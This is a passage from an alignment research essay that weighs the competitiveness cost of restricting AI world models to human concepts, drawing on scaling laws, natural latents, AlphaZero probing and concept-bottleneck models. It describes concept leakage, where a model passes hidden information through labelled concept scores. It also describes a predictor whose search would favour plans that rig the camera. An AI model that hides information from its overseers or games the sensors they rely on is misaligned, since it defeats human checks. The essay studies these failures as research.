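Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published series of training runs, fitted a scaling law to each by the standard method, and then searched for other laws that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, the laws' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of the difference arose because the standard method hadn't found the best fit. But in an artificial example where both fits were within 1% of the best possible, the estimates still differed by a factor of 75.

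A multiplier of 2.65 is much smaller than these uncertainties. This comparison may be a little unfair, because two models trained on the same data may share some of the error, so the ratio between them could be better known than either forecast. But the multiplier depends on the difference between two exponents, and small errors in that difference have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that improvements from LSTMs to the models of 2023 had multiplied training efficiency by 3,360. When the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents was changed by 25% in either direction, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860.

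The statistical intervals usually reported with a fit don't cover all of this. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that even with the data behind Chinchilla, one of the best-known scaling laws, the fitted values change with the range of runs included. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that many omit details needed to reproduce the fit.

The best check is to predict the loss of a larger run and then train it. Chen and colleagues did this with a model that used eight times the computation of any run in their fit, and its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast. They count this as a success, and the forecast is good, but 0.03 nats is also the entire gap in the 5% example. A forecast this accurate could therefore still miss a 2.65-fold increase in the computation needed.

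Tuning is another source of error. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their new designs with settings chosen for the standard model, its loss rose by 0.0078 and its better exponent disappeared. A developer who adds a concept restriction but keeps the old settings may therefore blame the restriction for worse performance that comes from poor tuning. The opposite mistake is to compare a carefully tuned restricted model with a weak or outdated unrestricted one instead of the unaligned benchmark.

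The combined effect of separate changes can't be found by simply multiplying their individual multipliers. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements whose individual savings multiply to a factor of 21.7 saved a factor of 7.9 when used together. So a developer who wants to use two restrictions has to test them together.

### From computation to months

A multiplier is also a delay. Suppose two developers always have the same amount of computation available, and it grows g-fold each year. The restricted developer can match a rival's current model once its own budget has grown k-fold, which takes

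delay in years = log k / log g

*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

Growth in training compute may slow. Part of it has come from longer training runs, which have grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

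| Growth per year | Delay for k = 1.38 | Delay for k = 2.65 | Delay for k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 2.2 months | 6.5 months | 2.6 years |
| 5× | 2.4 months | 7.3 months | 2.9 years |
| 4× | 2.8 months | 8.4 months | 3.3 years |
| 3.6× | 3.1 months | 9.2 months | 3.6 years |

Because computation grows exponentially, even a large multiplier amounts to a delay of a few years, though that may be a long time in a race. Some growing multipliers also look harmless when converted to delays. If computation grows fivefold a year, a millionfold increase takes about 8.6 years, and by then the exponent of 0.049 would have put the restricted developer only two months behind. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a multiplier of 352 at 2023 budgets for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, which would put a developer still using LSTMs about 3.6 years behind.

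The conversion leaves out better training methods. The delay will be shorter if both developers can adopt them and they help the restricted model just as much, but longer if they work only on models without the restriction. A developer could also avoid the delay by spending k times as much today, if it could get the money and the chips.

### What average loss hides

Models with equal loss may not be equally good, although everything so far has treated them that way. The loss is an average over mostly ordinary text, or mostly ordinary footage for the SmartVault, and human concepts probably work well for ordinary things. The argument for unrestricted training is strongest where people understand little, and such cases may contribute almost nothing to the average.

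Suppose one word in 10,000 belongs to a problem of this kind, and the restriction adds 3 nats to the loss on those words but has no effect elsewhere. On those words, the model gives the right answer about a twentieth of the probability it would otherwise have had, but average loss rises by only 0.0003 nats. With a reducible loss of 0.6 nats and α = 0.05, the compute multiplier is a negligible 1.01, even though the restricted model is nearly useless on the hardest problems.

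Something similar happens when developers compress models. Average loss can be a good guide to the general damage but a poor guide to the loss of a particular rare ability. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compares the perplexity (a measure that rises and falls with average loss) of small language models whose parameters have been rounded to save memory with their ability to define rare words. Two groups of compressed models showed the same change in perplexity, but one had lost 43.6% of its definitions, about twelve times the share that the other had lost. Across the nine most heavily compressed models, however, ranking the damage by perplexity gave almost the same order as ranking it by the definitions test.

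Perplexity can also hide a failure on a long sequence, because a single wrong prediction has little effect on an average over many correct ones. In a copying experiment in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a model continued one long sequence correctly and failed on another, but the perplexities of the two sequences grew closer as the sequences got longer.

A predictor that is wrong about only a few strange plans can still be a serious problem for the vault's owner. If it wrongly expects those plans to go well, a search for the plan with the best predicted footage will tend to find them. Average loss on ordinary plans is a poor measure of how often that would happen.

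One remedy is to compute a separate multiplier for each kind of problem that matters. These multipliers can differ a lot from the one based on loss. At 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, Chen and colleagues' growing model had a 1.8-fold advantage over the standard design in the computation needed to reach the same loss. When they instead compared the computation needed to match the scores of GPT-3 models of various sizes on a set of benchmark tasks, the advantage was 2.5- to 3.5-fold.

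Results on individual tasks are harder to extrapolate, however. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that, more often than not, performance followed no predictable scaling law. On some tasks it improved suddenly, on some it got worse before getting better, and on others it showed no trend. Curves like these may not yield a single multiplier.

Looking at the loss on each word may help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts task performance from these losses and the model's earlier scores. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were 44% better than those of a standard method based on average loss. Some of that gain may come from using a more flexible forecaster, but the result fits the view that averaging discards useful information. A developer testing a concept restriction could at least publish the words or situations where the loss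 rose most, alongside the average.

### Running the model and labelling the concepts

A restricted developer who catches up by training a larger model also pays more for every forecast, and a successful model may make forecasts for years. Under the Chinchilla law, developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. With 2.65 times the training computation, the model is therefore about 1.63 times as large, and each forecast costs about 1.63 times as much. If the unrestricted developer spends 100 units on training and another 100 on running the model, the restricted developer spends 265 and 163, or 2.14 times as much in total.

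Restricting a model to human concepts may also require extra parameters. In Madsen and colleagues' design, the part of the network that handles concepts makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and about 4% of one with 8 billion. They expect that share to fall below 1% at the largest scales. Measuring this overhead in small models therefore exaggerates it, although the forecast assumes that the list of concepts stays the same length as the model learns about more of the world.

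Training also requires concept labels. Madsen and colleagues built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their formula for training computation covers only the network and its concept layer, so the computation used for labelling must be added.

The extra computation can be modest if the labelling model is small. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running a model takes about two. A labelling model one tenth the size of the main model therefore adds about 3% to the training computation, and one of equal size adds a third. Developers can also reuse the labels for later models, so they don't have to repeat the labelling computation.

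The time needed for human judgment doesn't shrink in the same way. People have to decide what a concept means and check that the labelling model applies it correctly, and cheaper chips don't make them faster. This may take little time for familiar concepts such as "diamond". But when a machine has only just discovered a concept, people must first learn it themselves, and no count of training computation includes that time.

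## Would the most predictive model use human concepts anyway?

If unrestricted training produces human concepts anyway, requiring them makes a model almost no less competitive. The restricted developer and the rival end up with much the same variables, so the compute multiplier stays near 1, and the main extra work is checking that the variables mean what they seem to mean.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the natural abstraction hypothesis, thinks something like this is more likely than not. The hypothesis is that the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so very different minds learning to predict it will mostly find the same ones. If that is true, he writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), most human concepts would have a faithful and fairly short translation into a powerful AI's ontology.

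### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem that makes part of the hypothesis precise. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models give the same probabilities for two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be the readings of two instruments, or the state of a room now and an hour from now. Each model explains the observations using latents, which are variables that nobody observes directly, like the vault's node D for whether the diamond is on its pedestal. Alice's latents may look nothing like Bob's. She wants to be certain that her latent is a function of his, whichever latent he chose.

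The only requirement on Bob is that his latent accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Under that assumption, Alice can be certain exactly when her own latent, Λ, meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that once you know Λ, X₁ gives you no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either X₁ or X₂ alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to being one. Any one chunk of the gas gives a very good estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, that chunk gives you almost no further information about another chunk far enough away.

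The proof uses the fact that Bob's latent must capture everything that X₁ and X₂ share. They share Λ, since either one reveals it, so Bob's latent must determine Λ. For the converse, Bob may use X₁ as his latent, so Alice's latent can be a function of his only if X₁ determines it. The same argument works for X₂, which gives redundancy. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

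Real concepts only roughly meet the conditions, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version with errors measured in bits. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

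If human concepts are natural latents between what a model has seen and what it must predict, restricting the model to them loses no information about what it must predict. In the earlier formula, a predictor given only the human description C, instead of the full state S, loses I(Y;S|C) bits. Let S be what the model has seen, X₁, let Y be what it must predict, X₂, and let C be a natural latent Λ. The loss is then I(X₂;X₁|Λ), which is zero because Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂. For example, a predictor given only the temperature of one chunk of gas can forecast a distant chunk as well as a predictor given the state of every molecule in the first.

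### Where the guarantee stops

A natural latent needn't be a concept that anyone has. In the original version of the vault's lock, charge in a relay decides whether the lock jams with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose the relay keeps its state for months. Ten nights of watching the lock would then identify the state about 99.9% of the time, and two separate ten-night records would be independent given that state. The relay's charge is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and the theorem would lead us to expect another good predictor to carry the same information. But the theorem doesn't imply that people have the concept, and those who think only in terms of cold and warm locks don't have it.

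The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell allow them to disagree about other things, but the guarantee doesn't cover those. This is a problem for an argument about competitiveness, because the standard objection concerns forecasts that the machine gets right and people don't. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary footage of an ordinary vault, but it fails for a plan that exploits physics nobody understands.

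Tampering causes a different problem. In the earlier plan, a robber gets in half the time and usually rigs the camera. X₁ is the camera's picture, and X₂ is the reading of a scale under the pedestal that the robber can't touch. The diamond satisfies mediation, and the scale reveals it perfectly. But the picture alone only reduces uncertainty about the diamond from 1 bit to 0.89 bits. The theorem therefore guarantees only that Bob's latent leaves no more than 0.89 bits of uncertainty, which is a very weak bound. If nobody ever rigged the camera, the uncertainty would be zero. So the diamond stops being a natural latent between these two instruments when there is tampering, which is the situation that worries the owner.

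She could choose other observables, such as two scales in different rooms, and the diamond might be natural over those. But finding observables that no plan can corrupt is close to the original problem.

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only in the special case where X₁ and X₂ satisfy some strict constraint and are otherwise independent. Even when Bob's latent determines Alice's, computing hers from his can be as hard as factoring the product of two large primes. The theorem guarantees that the other model contains the information, but restricting a model to human concepts requires a variable that a person can find and that the model uses.

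Whether people and machines converge on the same concepts is therefore an empirical matter, and Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence that they do. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have largely worked out the possible meanings before they heard it. Researchers also find a lot of recognisable structure inside today's networks. There is a theoretical reason to expect convergence too. A natural latent carries the least information that still accounts for everything two observables have in common, so a predictor that must compress its information is under some pressure to compute it.

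### Do networks agree with one another?

Some of the evidence that Wentworth and Lorell cite comes from comparing networks with one another. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their test measures whether two models represent the same items as similar. For example, a vision model might represent one photograph in a captioned set as most similar to ten others. If a language model represents that photograph's caption as most similar to the captions of the same ten, the two models' agreement on that item is scored as 1. If none of the ten match, it is scored as 0.

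Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text had internal representations more similar to those of vision models, even though the language models weren't trained on images. But the similarity scores were low, reaching only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper left open whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a real difference between the models.

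A more basic limitation here is that the test involves no humans, so two networks could agree on a way of grouping photographs that no person would recognise. Even if they agree on a human grouping, the training data may be responsible, because people's concepts shaped what they photographed and how they wrote the captions. A developer who wants to predict text or ordinary video can reasonably count on the data to lead a network towards human concepts, but readings from a fusion reactor may not have that effect.

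### The expectation of alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects nearly the opposite of natural abstraction. Wentworth quotes his claim that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doesn't use human concepts. On this view, decoding the numbers inside a network wouldn't help much, because the thinking they encode wouldn't translate into human thought. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right. That is a judgment with no measurement behind it, but it is a substantial probability from someone whose research programme assumes the opposite.

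Wentworth also considers what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. AI systems' concepts would grow more alien as the systems became more powerful. In an extreme version, a human concept translated into the system's own terms would be too long to fit inside the system. Requiring human concepts would then make the model far less competitive, because a model with no room for the translation of "diamond" has no room for both the translation and whatever makes its predictions good.

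A reply under Wentworth's post, which another commenter, Martin Randall, treats as Yudkowsky's, is much milder. According to it, an AI's ontology may noticeably match the human one for concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and it would be unsurprising if the AI had a distinct thought about electrons. The expected mismatch is larger for concepts about possible actions, and much larger for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. One example is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and a machine that never experiences effort may have no such concept. It might instead sort problems by how well seven different methods work on them.

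Randall points out that this is far from the 2022 statement Wentworth quotes. The difference matters a lot for a concept restriction. The owner of the SmartVault wants to read off the locations of diamonds and robbers and the state of the camera, which are mostly facts about the natural world. If the milder view is right, those concepts are the most likely to survive unrestricted training, so requiring them should make the model only slightly less competitive. The owner would have less reason to expect this if she also wanted the model to represent whether a plan is acceptable, since that depends on people.

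Even there, the most predictive model may represent some human concepts, because people act on their concepts and representing them can help predict what people do. Lucius Bushnaq argued in the same discussion that it would probably be useful for an AI to represent what people call their values, even where their behaviour doesn't match, because people use these ideas to model themselves. He compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. Similarly, a thief's plans depend on what the thief thinks a diamond is. But a model could represent "diamond" only as something thieves believe in, and use entirely different variables to work out what is on the pedestal, which are the variables the owner needs.

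### Dogs, physics and chess pieces

We should also expect more convergence in some subjects than in others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons an AI might move away from human concepts. There may be many equally good ways to divide up reality, with the human way reflecting human needs and brains. Other concepts may be more useful for a hard task. And the true structure of the world may be so strange that a model moves further from human concepts as it gets closer to that structure.

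But the essay notes that limited computation can favor human concepts. Quantum mechanics gives a deeper account of a cannonball than classical mechanics does, but using it to calculate where the ball will land would take an absurd amount of computation. That is a good reason for a predictor with limited computation to keep the crude human concept. Sometimes, however, an unfamiliar concept takes less computation, as when new mathematics shortens a long calculation.

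The essay predicts that human concepts of everyday objects will last. A weak image classifier may identify dogs by a confused mixture of cues, and a better one may use features closer to those people use. An even better classifier may gain nothing by abandoning those features, because there might be no better way to predict what people will call a dog. Theoretical concepts are less likely to last, since people themselves keep replacing them. Physics has changed since the ancient Greeks, while the concept of a dog has stayed roughly the same. The essay also predicts that advanced systems will invent concepts for special purposes, as people invented "pawn" when they invented chess, and two minds have little reason to invent the same ones.

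Models would then become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder to understand once they pass it, at least in the theoretical and specialised parts of their knowledge. If so, restricting them to human concepts would seem to reduce performance only slightly in experiments with today's models of familiar things, but would reduce it more later, in the fields where developers most want to lead.

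This division seems more plausible to me than either extreme view would be, but the essay gives arguments for it and no measurements.

### What AlphaZero learned without human games

Chess is a cleaner test, because a chess program can reach superhuman strength without any data from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts inside its network. McGrath later wrote that his interest in the natural abstraction hypothesis partly motivated the work.

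The team took its concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose human designers had written formulas for things like king safety, and added 116 of its own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple weighted sum of the network's internal activity that estimates the concept's value. They fitted most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. They also tried the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, to check that the probes' accuracy came from the network's training.

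Many concepts that the probes could barely recover at the start of training were easy to recover after about 32,000 of the million steps. AlphaZero also learned to assign the pieces roughly the values given in chess books. It did so without seeing human games or being rewarded for playing like a person, which is good evidence that any strong learner can find some human concepts, at least in a game whose rules and pieces people designed.

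Finding a concept in a network doesn't show that the network relies on it. In the same study, probes could recover Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns the mix of pieces each side has, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before its outputs. When McGrath and colleagues used six Stockfish concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions, imbalance got almost no weight. AlphaZero had the information but apparently made little use of it, like the imagined diamond neuron that plays no part in forecasting the footage.

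For some concepts the match also weakened as AlphaZero improved. Its representation of threats grew closer to Stockfish's formula and then moved away, and something similar happened in the later layers for the value of material. We would expect this rise and fall if concepts become alien past human ability. But a formula in an old chess program only roughly captures what a grandmaster means by a threat, so AlphaZero may have moved away from the formula without moving away from the grandmaster's concept. McGrath and colleagues also searched the network for patterns without starting from human labels, and they couldn't explain most of the patterns they found in later layers.

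Different training runs of AlphaZero didn't fully agree either. In one well-known opening position where experts consider two replies equally good, two runs gave one of the replies a probability of about 90% and two other runs gave it less than 8%. These are differences in move preference, so the runs may still share their concepts. But the disagreement is mildly encouraging for restricting a model to human concepts, because the more equally good models training can produce, the more likely it is that one of them satisfies the restriction.

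### Teaching grandmasters

AlphaZero also has concepts that people lack, and researchers have tried to teach people some of them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. For each comparison, they searched for a candidate concept, meaning a direction in the network's internal activity that was stronger along the preferred line.

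They then discarded any concept they couldn't teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet have it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also discarded concepts that didn't fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games, which removed 27.1% of what was left. Together, these filters would leave about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. Many of the discarded concepts were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so their removal doesn't mean they were beyond human understanding.

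The four grandmasters who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank them by name in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study. Each player first tried to solve puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles drawn from the same concepts. A correct answer was the move AlphaZero would play.

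| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four players' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is about right for a study of four people. There was no comparison group, and they acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. They think this is less likely because the players already look for such moves professionally.

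The concepts themselves are at least as informative as the scores. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square to provoke a pawn move, with the plan of retreating to the grandmaster's square afterwards. The pawn move weakened the black king's position just enough to make a later white queen sacrifice work. Players already knew about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. Another plan from the same concept struck them as "not natural".

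Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people partly in when it treats a concept as relevant. It gives less weight to counting pieces and more to space and activity, and it switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If that is the main difference, restricting the model to human concepts might reduce its performance only slightly, since it could still combine them in its own way. Also forcing it to weigh those concepts as people do would rule out the plans that surprised the grandmasters.

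The study shows that people can close some of the gap, though the grandmasters still left more than half of the new puzzles unsolved. It also didn't test the ability the vault's owner needs, which is to look at a variable in the network and say what it means. Schut and colleagues didn't tell the grandmasters what the concepts were and had no written definitions to give them. The grandmasters learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves without learning to interpret its variables.

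### Adding with angles

A tiny network provides an example where people did get that far. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means that the count returns to 0 after 112, as a clock's hours return to 1 after 12. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result were too large. The network had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to combine the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

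cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and the frequency w sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct. With one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct one. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies. A wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another, so the correct answer has a clearly higher total.

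Gradient descent could have found the ordinary human method of addition, but it found another. This is evidence against the idea that a learner will always arrive at the concepts people would use. But sines and cosines are human concepts too, and once Nanda and colleagues had identified them, anyone with some mathematics could follow the method. Limiting the network to the concepts people normally use for addition would therefore have excluded this solution, but allowing any concept people could learn would not have. The network was small and its task had an exact mathematical answer, so it would be rash to generalise to a model of the world, which may have no such tidy description.

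### Natural concepts or cheap science

Restricting a model to human concepts could make it only slightly less competitive in practice, even if we can always imagine a world where the restriction makes it much less so. Human concepts might be natural enough for the models that matter, or people might be able to learn new concepts about as fast as machines find them.

Natural concepts stop being the best ones for prediction once a model has enough computation. With unlimited computation, the best way to predict the air in a room is to simulate every molecule, without using temperature. A very weak model, meanwhile, may not have recognisable concepts at all. If human concepts are the best available somewhere in between, their competitiveness depends on whether that range includes the models developers will compete with, particularly the dangerous ones. The molecular simulation would at least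 be easy to translate into human concepts, since anyone could average over the molecules to recover the temperature. A tangle of correlations in a model of intermediate ability could be much harder to translate.

An experiment with AlphaZero gives some support to the hope that science can be done with few resources. When Schut and colleagues taught a concept to an earlier version of the network, 50 passes through a small set of examples improved its performance on that concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training would have. But the student network had the same design as its teacher and copied the teacher's choices directly.

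People are slower to learn concepts. Each grandmaster studied at most four, with four worked puzzles for each. Madsen and colleagues built a library of 33,000 concepts for language models, and at four concepts each, it would take more than 8,000 grandmasters to cover that many. The number might be much lower, because AI assistants could do some of the teaching and people could specialise. If science did become easy enough, people could often work out for themselves whether a plan was safe, and a readable world model would mainly save them time.

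Larger experiments could reduce the uncertainty about natural concepts, but even if they showed that models use more human concepts as they grow, the trend could reverse before models became powerful enough to be dangerous. Evidence from models that already exceed people at a task is therefore more useful. The evidence from AlphaZero is mixed and comes from only one game. The model learned familiar piece values, but nobody has explained many of the patterns in its later layers.

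## What has it cost to route predictions through labelled concepts?

Some researchers have compared models with a concept restriction to models without one. Most of this work uses a concept bottleneck, a layer of labelled human concepts through which a model's prediction must pass. One part of the model, f, turns the input x into a score for each concept, and another part, g, turns the scores into the prediction. In the SmartVault, f might turn the latest footage into "robber inside: 0.97" and "diamond on pedestal: 0.02", and g would have to forecast the next picture from a list of such scores.

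Someone has to label each training example with its concepts, c, as well as its outcome, y. Training then minimises two losses together:

L_task(g(f(x)), y) + λ · L_concept(f(x), c)

L_task penalises wrong predictions, and L_concept penalises scores that differ from the labels. L_concept is a concrete version of the penalty Karnofsky imagined, using labels instead of digital neuroscientists.

Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 and tried it on two tasks. The first was grading diseased knees from X-rays, using concepts such as bone spurs and joint-space width. The bottleneck's errors were slightly smaller than an ordinary network's. The second was telling 200 species of birds apart in photographs, using attributes such as wing colour. An ordinary network got about 17.5% of the birds wrong, compared with about 20% for a bottleneck trained on both losses at once and about 24% for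 one whose two parts were trained separately.

The knee result is less encouraging than it looks, because doctors use those same concepts to decide the grade, so finer details of the X-ray add little. People have no such set of concepts for deciding what a camera will show next.

### Scores that carry more than their labels

The gap between 20% and 24% on the birds also matters. When the two parts train separately, g learns from the true labels, so it can only learn what the labels mean. When they train together, f can adjust its scores in any way that helps g, as long as they still roughly match the labels. The scores then carry information that isn't in their labels, which researchers call concept leakage.

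The vault's lock shows how this can happen. In the original version, a relay decides whether the lock jams, and people only have the concepts "cold" and "warm". Suppose that f gives these invented scores:

| State | Temperature | Score for "cold" | Chance of jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cold | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| 2 | cold | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| 3 | warm | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 4 | warm | 0.10 | 0.1 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept always matches the thermometer when someone checks it. But g can learn that very confident scores mean a jam and less confident ones don't. It then forecasts as well as it would with direct access to the relay, with a loss of 0.469 bits instead of 1 bit.

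The concept loss does little to discourage this. It averages 0.083 bits for these scores, while the better forecasts reduce the forecast loss by 0.531 bits, so the leak lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 6.4. If f instead used scores of 0.999 and 0.99 for a cold lock, and 0.001 and 0.01 for a warm one, the concept loss would fall to 0.008 bits and λ would have to exceed about 67 to prevent the leak. In this small example, rounding each score to yes or no before passing it to g would stop the leak, and the forecast loss would return to 1 bit.

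A developer who measured only accuracy would conclude that the model could predict just as well when limited to "cold" and "warm", but it kept its accuracy because it didn't stay within that limit.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) traces the discovery of leakage to Mahinpei and colleagues in 2021, who found that joint training caused a lot of leakage even when they removed the correlations between concepts. The bird results fit this account. When Koh and colleagues trained g on f's scores after f had finished learning, the error was still about 24%, so adapting g to f's mistakes doesn't explain why joint training did better. Some of the 4 points may still be legitimate, since joint training can also make f prioritize the attributes that matter most for telling species apart.

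Other studies in the survey tested whether a concept's score depends on the right part of the picture. One found that the background also affected scores. In another, researchers covered the part of the image that showed a concept, and the models still gave the concept a value. Sinha and Zhang take this as a sign that the models don't understand the images well. This result is weaker evidence of leakage, because a person who recognised a bird's species could also guess the colour of its hidden beak.

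Christiano anticipated much of this when he warned Karnofsky about neurons that merely look interesting. A bottleneck prevents the crudest form of that problem, because the prediction has to pass through the labelled scores. Leakage is closer to the case in the ARC report's footnote, where a net's nodes stay the same but their meanings change. The "cold" score still tracks temperature, but it also carries information that its label doesn't describe. An owner who reads both 0.90 and 0.99 as "cold" will miss the difference that decides whether her lock jams.

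### Giving the extra information its own route

One explanation of leakage is that the labelled layer is too small. If the task needs more information than the concepts can hold, training will encode the extra information in the concept scores. A natural remedy is to give that information another route to the final predictor. Sinha and Zhang describe several designs that do this by adding unlabelled concepts, adding a residual channel that bypasses the concepts, or giving the final predictor the original image as well.

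With the lock, a developer could pass along the temperature and one unlabelled bit. Training would use the bit for the relay, so the "cold" score would no longer have to carry extra information. The loss would be 0.469 bits, the same as with no restriction. The owner could trust the temperature reading, but the forecast of a jam would depend entirely on the unlabelled bit.

This makes it hard to interpret later reports that newer designs have recovered the accuracy lost in early bottlenecks. Relaxing the bottleneck can recover accuracy without making human concepts any better at predicting. Better concepts, or a model that represents its uncertainty about them, can also improve accuracy. But of the ten architectures compared in the survey, Sinha and Zhang credit only four with preventing leakage, and none has all six of the properties they looked for.

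### A library of 33,000 concepts

Nearly all of these experiments used small sets of concepts and narrow tasks. In by far the largest test, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that this layer leaves the model competitive, since it serves the model to users through a product called Clarity. But it has released the model, so outsiders can examine it.

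Nobody had a list of human concepts broad enough for general text, so the team built one, called Atlas. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model describe each passage with free-form tags, which produced about 14 million different tags. A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, and the team discarded roughly 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model then named the remaining groups, and the team merged near-duplicates. The final list has 33,732 labels. About 130 of them cover things like tone, and the rest describe subject matter.

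Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens of training text with the team's smaller network would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 2.4% of the computation that went into Steerling-8B.

A language model can confidently name a meaningless group of words, so Madsen and colleagues also tested the concepts on people. For 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with each one. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%. Annotators then compared possible names without knowing where each came from. They gave the Atlas names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The naming comparison covered only 34 concepts, but it suggests the Atlas names are about as good as people's own. The coherence ratings suggest that a sizeable minority of the concepts may be muddled.

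These ratings concern the library. They can't show that a variable inside Steerling-8B means what its name suggests.

### Known, unknown and residual

A language model's body, the large stack of layers that does most of its work, produces a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the hidden state. Normally a final layer turns the hidden state directly into a score for every possible next word. Madsen and colleagues put a concept module between the two. It splits the hidden state, h, into three parts:

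h = h_known + h_unknown + h_residual

The known part is a weighted sum of directions, one for each labelled concept, and the weights are the model's estimates of how strongly each concept is present. The unknown part works the same way with 101,196 further "concepts" that training invents and nobody labels in advance. The residual is whatever the other two leave out. Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, the score of any word y is the sum of what each part contributes:

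score(y) = w_y · h_known + w_y · h_unknown + w_y · h_residual

Here w_y is the final layer's list of weights for that word. The sum is exact, so a user can calculate how much each concept added to that word's score.

Exactness is easy to get, though. In any network, you can choose any vector v and write h exactly as v plus the rest. The split is useful only if the known part contributes substantially to the predictions. Madsen and colleagues warn that a decomposition whose residual dominates would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

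The team uses several training rules to prevent this. A concept loss rewards the module for detecting the labelled concepts. Each label applies to a whole passage, so the loss depends only on the predicted chance that the concept appears somewhere in it. If the model gives a concept a 1% chance at each of 100 positions, that chance is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Another loss trains the unknown part to reproduce whatever the true labels can't account for, and a third discourages it from duplicating the known part. The team also randomly removes some of the residual during training so that the model doesn't rely on it too heavily.

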